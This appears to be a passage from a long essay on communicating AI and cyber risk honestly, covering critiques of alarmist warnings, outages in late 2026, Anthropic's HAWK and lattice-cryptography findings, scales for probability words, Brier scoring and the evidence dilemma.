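| Determinism | Presents a future harm as certain | An expert says people "should absolutely expect" more attacks |

Lawson's best charge is that of turning fact into fiction. Marcus supported his suggestion about AI agents with a link to a Wikipedia page, but Lawson found that the page didn't mention them. Politico had asked security experts about the same possibility, and they thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods. Marcus did write "may", so he did not state a falsehood. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake had gone further by partly blaming a worm for the 2003 blackout.

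The Associated Press said that nobody knew whether the French attack involved AI, then quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor, who thought it might have come from an AI laboratory's experiment, as when OpenAI broke into an Australian health department website. Readers had no evidence for this, and France's later accusation against Iran makes it less likely. Chandrasekaran also predicted that AI would lead to more such attacks. More came three weeks later, but there was still no evidence that AI was responsible.

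Lawson's criticism of Marcus's vague language is partly unfair. Lawson lists "alarmed" and "racing" among the words that suggest severity without specifying the damage, but Marcus was quoting Axios. "Ominously" and "mayhem" are Marcus's own words. Some of his vaguest writing is at the end, where he predicts that "things will get worse" without giving a date or measure.

He also claims that an earlier prediction came true. In January 2025 Politico published his warning of a "perfect storm" in cybersecurity as one of 15 scenarios for that year. He gave four reasons: cheap AI for fraud, models that attackers could trick, insecure code written by AI, and a government cutting back on enforcement. He lists the attacks of October 2026 and concludes, "Well, here we are." But those attacks came ten months after the end of 2025, and old refrigeration controllers left connected to the internet don't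 match any of his four reasons.

Lawson overstates his case that Marcus conflates different harms. He says that Marcus groups deepfakes and education with the cyberattacks as "news of this sort", but in the post that phrase introduces only other cyberattacks. Marcus mentions education and deepfakes later, as examples in his argument that current models cause many kinds of harm. He would have conflated the two issues if he had offered deepfakes as evidence that AI could shut down a bank.

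### Can a manipulative warning be true?

Marcus's broader claim, that existing models already help criminals, could still be true even if Lawson is right about every tactic. CrowdStrike's investigation of the thefts from South Korean banks supports the claim, and Lawson's analysis of Marcus's wording doesn't bear on that evidence.

A rhetorical tactic is evidence that a warning is false only if the tactic is more common in false warnings than in true ones. If 60% of false warnings and 40% of true ones were vague, noticing the vagueness should lower a reader's confidence in a warning from 50% to 40%. Nobody has measured these rates. Lawson has mainly studied warnings about cyber catastrophes that didn't happen, so he can show that the tactics were common in false alarms but not that they were rarer in warnings that came true.

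Some true warnings have had the same faults. Before 2020, public health experts often said that another pandemic was a matter of when, not if, usually without giving a date, and they were right. Lawson also uses loaded language, including "AI doom entrepreneurs" and "media stenographers", and he too used the anniversary of the September 2001 attacks to make a point about AI, but those habits don't refute his argument either.

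His five tactics don't all count equally against a claim, however. To show that someone has turned fact into fiction, a critic has to examine the evidence about the event, as Lawson did with the refrigerators, and that evidence can count directly against the claim. Ambiguity and determinism are faults in how a speaker presents a claim. They are good reasons to ask for a probability, a date or a source, and the answer may be convincing.

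### A week of outages

Between 11 and 17 November, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Anyone who remembered the failing banks and colliding airliners in *Cyber War* could have mistaken these failures for the beginning of that scenario.

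The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. These statements might have needed correcting later, but officials were more careful than the unnamed sources who had told *60 Minutes* that hackers caused a blackout in Brazil.

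Many people wanted a larger explanation. Nicole Perlroth, a former *New York Times* cybersecurity reporter, posted a long thread on why so much had broken at once. It drew more than a million views and praise from across the political spectrum, according to Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026), whose headline was far more frightening than anything officials had said.

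AI was indirectly connected to the outages. Organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and a rushed repair can break a working system. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs. If repairs often cause failures, responding to warnings costs more than it appears to. For example, if outages raise the cost of a response from 1% to 5% of the loss it would prevent, responding is worthwhile only when the probability of that loss is at least 5%, rather than 1%. Testing repairs first would reduce that cost, but it would give attackers more time.

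### Who believed the warnings

President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Clayton, which the *Washington Examiner* reported would be called the "Super Intelligence Force". By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

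Trump had moved towards accepting some precautions, but a president can want guardrails against hacking or fraud without believing that AI will kill everyone. The reasons for the change are also unclear, because the French attack, Hinton's briefing and a midterm election all came between the first statement and the last.

Political commentators distrusted the people giving the warnings more than they doubted the danger. In *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, published on a left-leaning website, Sumner (2026) wrote that the public quickly decided AI was "a paper tiger" once company leaders began asking the government to stop them. Sumner suggested that those leaders may be liars but thought their products could still cause a worldwide disaster. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, published on the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) dismissed much of the talk of doom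 but took cyberattacks and economic damage seriously.

Sumner was probably wrong about the public. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, most American adults said that AI was developing too fast, which they would be unlikely to say if they thought it was harmless. But they may have said this because they feared for their jobs or disliked fake videos, so the poll doesn't show that they believed Hinton's 10% or trusted the companies. Measuring a loss of credibility would require asking the same people about the same speakers before and after a failed warning.

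People who defend networks showed more clearly that they believed the warnings. Eggers said her agency was concerned about a rise in incidents over six months, partly because of AI, though it couldn't say whether AI had played any part in the attack on the freezers. Lee's idea of judging belief by behaviour also works better for computer security than for extinction, because an organisation that takes a security warning seriously can take practical steps. By November many organisations were installing patches so quickly that they risked breaking their own systems.

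## How to state a real danger without inflating it

People who warn about AI can avoid the mistakes that made earlier warnings hard to trust, even when the danger is frightening. The table lists seven practices, each with a failure it would have prevented or exposed.

| Practice | Failure it answers | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate capability, use and harm | A working paper counted every attack by eight gangs as an AI attack | Statements get longer and duller | Judgement |
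| Give test conditions and denominators | Officials counted probes of Pentagon computers without saying how many got in | Readers may lose the main point | Evidence from medicine |
| Attach a probability, a date and a criterion for being wrong | AI company leaders warned of a "limited window" with no closing date | The speaker can visibly fail | Experiments on probabilities |
| Release evidence, or let independent experts inspect it | Unnamed officials said that spies had entered the power grid | Attackers may learn from it | Individual cases |
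| Disclose interests | Readers took McAfee's trillion-dollar figure for university research | Disclosure can backfire | Experiments, with discouraging results |
| Name a workable response | *American Blackout* frightened viewers and gave them almost nothing to do | The advice may be premature | Experiments |
| Publish a record of past warnings | Gary Marcus counted attacks from October 2026 towards a forecast for 2025 | Forecasters may stick to easy questions | Studies of forecasters, not of AI companies |

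### Saying exactly what happened

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK was only a candidate for an American standard, and Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* made clear that the result did not affect any system in use. In the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, the entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classed the finding as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", because it could lead to harm but hadn't yet.

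In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For example, researchers should write that a model did well on a particular multiple-choice test, not that it understands language. This rule works well for claims about capabilities, but applied strictly it would forbid most forecasts, because no experiment can demonstrate what criminals will do next year.

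A 1995 warning about contraceptive pills shows why denominators matter. British drug regulators said that newer pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women heard only that it had doubled and stopped taking the pill. England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 more abortions the following year.

Even a careful statement can lose its conditions when it is reported. In November 2024 British media reported that the minister Pat McFadden would tell a NATO conference that Putin was "ready to cripple Britain with cyberattacks". According to Chatham House, McFadden did say that Russia could turn off the lights for millions, but in a passage about the war in Ukraine. He may have changed the speech, or journalists may have misunderstood it. A speaker can reduce this risk by putting the main condition in the same sentence as the claim.

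### Words for probability

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, took this to mean about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which gives each expression of likelihood a percentage range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a different scale.

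| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

A writer who describes a probability in words has to name the scale, because a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist.

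The US intelligence community and the IPCC both separate the probability of an event from confidence in that estimate, which depends on how good the evidence is. The intelligence directive ICD 203 tells analysts not to state both in one sentence. The IPCC bases confidence on the evidence and on how far experts agree. For example, we can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10% deserves low confidence, because the evidence is thin and other experts give very different figures.

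Defining probability terms such as "very likely" doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean a probability much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers understood the term better when the number appeared beside it. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded more than 800,000 geopolitical forecasts into ranges like those that intelligence analysts use, and found that this made the forecasts less accurate.

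The intelligence scale is especially unsuitable for catastrophes, because "almost no chance" covers everything from 1% to 5% and no term covers anything rarer. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is barely worthwhile if the chance of that loss is 1%, and clearly worthwhile if the chance is 5%. Most readers who saw only "almost no chance" would probably do nothing in either case.

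A forecast also needs a date and a test. Someone worried about power grids might write: "We estimate a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, an attack carried out mainly by AI will cut electricity to at least 100,000 people for a day, according to the utility or a government investigation." The figures are invented, but readers of such a warning would know when to check and what to look for. A narrow test can, however, miss harm people care about, such as an attack on the water supply.

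### Grading a record of warnings

The Brier score is one way to grade a series of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose four people each make forecasts about the same ten possible attacks, one of which happens.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the attack that happened | Forecast for each of the other nine | Brier score |
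|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 90% | 90% | 0.73 |
| Sceptic | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Cautious forecaster | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Discerning forecaster | 50% | 5% | 0.03 |

For the discerning forecaster, the attack that happened contributes (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25, and the other nine contribute 0.05² each, or 0.0225 together. Dividing the total of 0.2725 by ten gives about 0.03.

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated but hardly beats the sceptic, because saying 10% every time doesn't help anyone tell the attacks apart. If a response uses 20 units and prevents a loss of 100, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 20%. People who follow the discerning forecaster respond once and use 20 units. Those who follow the alarmist respond ten times and use 200. Those who follow the cautious forecaster or the sceptic never respond and lose 100.

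In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate, though the analysts were less confident than their record justified. AI companies could keep a similar record, but it would be useful only if somebody logged every forecast before its outcome was known and kept the ones that failed. Jack Clark's review of the GPT-2 warnings was honest, but he wrote it five years later and had no probabilities to score.

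### Checking the evidence and the motive

Brito and Watkins wanted officials to release evidence that outsiders could check, and the HAWK case shows how quickly such evidence can settle a question. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that Claude found a weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. The attack cut the work of recovering a secret key in the smallest test version from 2⁶⁴ operations to about 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme. Their agreement is unusually good evidence because they had every reason to look for a mistake in the attack.

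Financial interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to a photo caption in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). The company published its next cryptographic results 11 days later, when new shareholders were presumably paying close attention.

Disclosing an interest is a weak safeguard by itself. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

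### Anthropic's lattice results

The papers Anthropic published on 30 November were about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the American standards agency, has based two standards on such problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs messages. Both are "post-quantum", meaning they should stay secure if somebody builds a large quantum computer. That computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the older methods that still protect much of the internet. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

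One of the four papers described a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind both standards. The other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers on 16 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment the same day as the papers.

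CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack's significance as asymptotic, meaning that its advantage appears only as the problem grows very large. Such an attack can be both a breakthrough and useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack takes 2^*n* steps on a problem of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 1,024, the new attack is slower, taking 2^2000 steps instead of 2^1024. At *n* = 4,096, it is faster than the old one but still takes 2^2880 steps, far too many for any computer to run.

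| Problem size | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = 256 (log₂ *n* = 8) | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| *n* = 8,192 (log₂ *n* = 13) | 2⁸¹⁹² steps | 2³³⁸⁰ steps |

The new attack is far less efficient than known attacks at the smaller size but far more efficient at the larger one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the relevant size at 256, even in their stronger versions, which add more components of that size. CIRG estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the weakest versions. Known attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical.

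CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but didn't know whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level their systems could support, and make sure they could replace an algorithm quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to lose secrets through a hurried change of keys.

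On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. NIST's opinion carries authority, but it gave no technical details, as the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. CIRG's cost estimate is better evidence because other cryptographers can check it.

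### Three versions of the claim

The same result could produce any of these reports:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Inflated | AI has cracked the encryption meant to protect banks and governments from quantum computers. |
| Dismissive | Anthropic's encryption scare was a stunt. The attack broke nothing and needs a computer that doesn't exist. |
| Accurate | An Anthropic model has found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind two encryption standards. It can't break them in practice, because even the weakest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a kind of computer nobody has built. Outside cryptographers expect the attack to improve but don't know whether it will become practical. They advise organisations to keep adopting the standards and be ready to replace them. |

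In the inflated version, "cracked" presents a theoretical capability as a practical one, and mentioning banks suggests that harm is close. Some real coverage went further before the papers came out. The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) said that AI was "no longer a force for good" and mentioned human extinction. On social media, people wrongly claimed that AI had broken RSA.

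Walsh (2026) comes close to the dismissive version in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*. Walsh describes the attack accurately but leaves out the expected improvements and how long the standards have to last, since spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. Walsh fairly complained that security staff had wasted time answering questions about rumours. But "stunt" is a claim about motive, and a company that only wanted to cause alarm had little reason to publish three papers supporting lattice cryptography. Anthropic also published its proofs in a form that a computer can check.

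The accurate version is longer, which is a disadvantage in a headline. But a short headline can still be fair, as Otto's was when it called the research a reason to pay attention and "not a reason to worry". The accurate version also lacks a probability and a date, because neither Anthropic nor CIRG gave one. Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", but didn't say how confident it was before or after. A cryptographer could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2030, someone will publish an attack on the weakest version of ML-KEM that needs less computation than the best attack known today. Readers could score that forecast, perhaps long before anyone was in danger.

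### When disclosure would help attackers

Anthropic could safely publish the lattice attack because nobody can use it, but other discoveries are more dangerous to reveal. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld their methods. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

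Their statement made some of the previous week's scepticism out of date. On 28 November, Cook (2026) had given a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that the companies weren't withholding encryption breakthroughs. The rumours were partly right, although people had linked them to the wrong result. Anyone who had concluded from "this attack broke nothing" that AI is no danger to encryption was mistaken.

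The secrecy also caused problems. The agencies and companies didn't name the affected algorithms, so experts tried to work them out from hints. Soghoian reports that Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. One US official felt the need to say, "People don't need to hoard food." Soghoian feared a replacement programme on the scale of Y2K, but without the years of planning.

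*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. His statement makes the claim somewhat more credible, but the NSA had briefed his agency, so the agency may not have checked the work independently.

A panel like CIRG could inspect such a discovery in confidence and publish only its conclusions. In some cases a company could also prove what it can do without revealing how. An independent cryptographer would encrypt a message with a new key, and the company would try to read it. This test works for a complete break, but an attack that exploits a lesser weakness might still take too much computation to demonstrate.

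Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and points out that the announcement of CIRG set off speculation. Waiting gave the reviewers time to work but didn't prevent that speculation. An early statement that the result concerned lattices and couldn't break anything in use would have given attackers very little useful information.

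### Will anyone listen to a careful warning?

A vivid exaggeration may attract more attention than a probability with conditions attached. Fear appeals are modestly persuasive, so a speaker who gives them up may lose some influence. But a careful warning about a frightening danger can still frighten people, and it is more effective when it includes advice on what to do.

Admitting uncertainty also seems to reduce trust less than speakers might expect. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust only slightly. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. The experiments used ordinary statistics, so people may respond differently to warnings of catastrophe.

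### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for proof can mean waiting until the harm has happened. The *International AI Safety Report*, which experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments and published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective if they act early, but may be unprepared when the danger arrives if they wait.

Which mistake is worse depends on whether the evidence or the harm is likely to come first. Suppose a threat has a 5% chance of being real, and a response that costs 1 unit would prevent a loss of 100. A government that waits pays nothing if the threat isn't real. If the threat is real, the government pays 1 unit if clear evidence arrives in time and loses 100 if the harm comes first. If the harm has an even chance of coming first, waiting has an expected cost of about 2.5 units, so it is better to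 act now for 1 unit. If the chance of the harm coming first is below about 19%, waiting has the lower expected cost.

The calculation assumes that the government must choose between a full response and none, but it can often take cheap steps immediately and decide in advance which evidence will trigger expensive ones. The move to post-quantum cryptography has followed roughly this pattern. In June 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete it, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Nobody had built a quantum computer that could break current encryption, but waiting for one would have left stored messages exposed. After the new discoveries, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027.

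This approach doesn't remove the need for judgement, because somebody has to choose the trigger before knowing how much warning it will give.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

A Brier score is little help in judging forecasts of a very rare event. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%. In every year without a catastrophe, both score almost zero, and the second does slightly better. In the year of the catastrophe, they score 0.98 and 0.9998, which are almost the same even though the first forecaster's estimate was a hundred times higher. Other scoring rules penalize the second forecaster much more heavily, but only after the catastrophe has happened.

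Forecasters can be graded sooner if they also predict when events that would come before the larger harm will happen, such as a model completing a particular cyber range or criminals using AI to shut down a hospital. A good record on these predictions is some reason to trust someone's larger warnings, but it isn't proof, because a person can correctly predict what AI will do and still misjudge the harm, as Clark did with GPT-2.

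A forecaster can also divide the catastrophe into steps and give a probability for each. Suppose one gives a 60% chance that AI will far surpass people by 2040, a 20% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 30% chance that they could not recover. Multiplying these gives a 3.6% chance of catastrophe. A critic who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at 1% gets 0.12%. The two can then argue about recovery, which is where Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy also disagreed.
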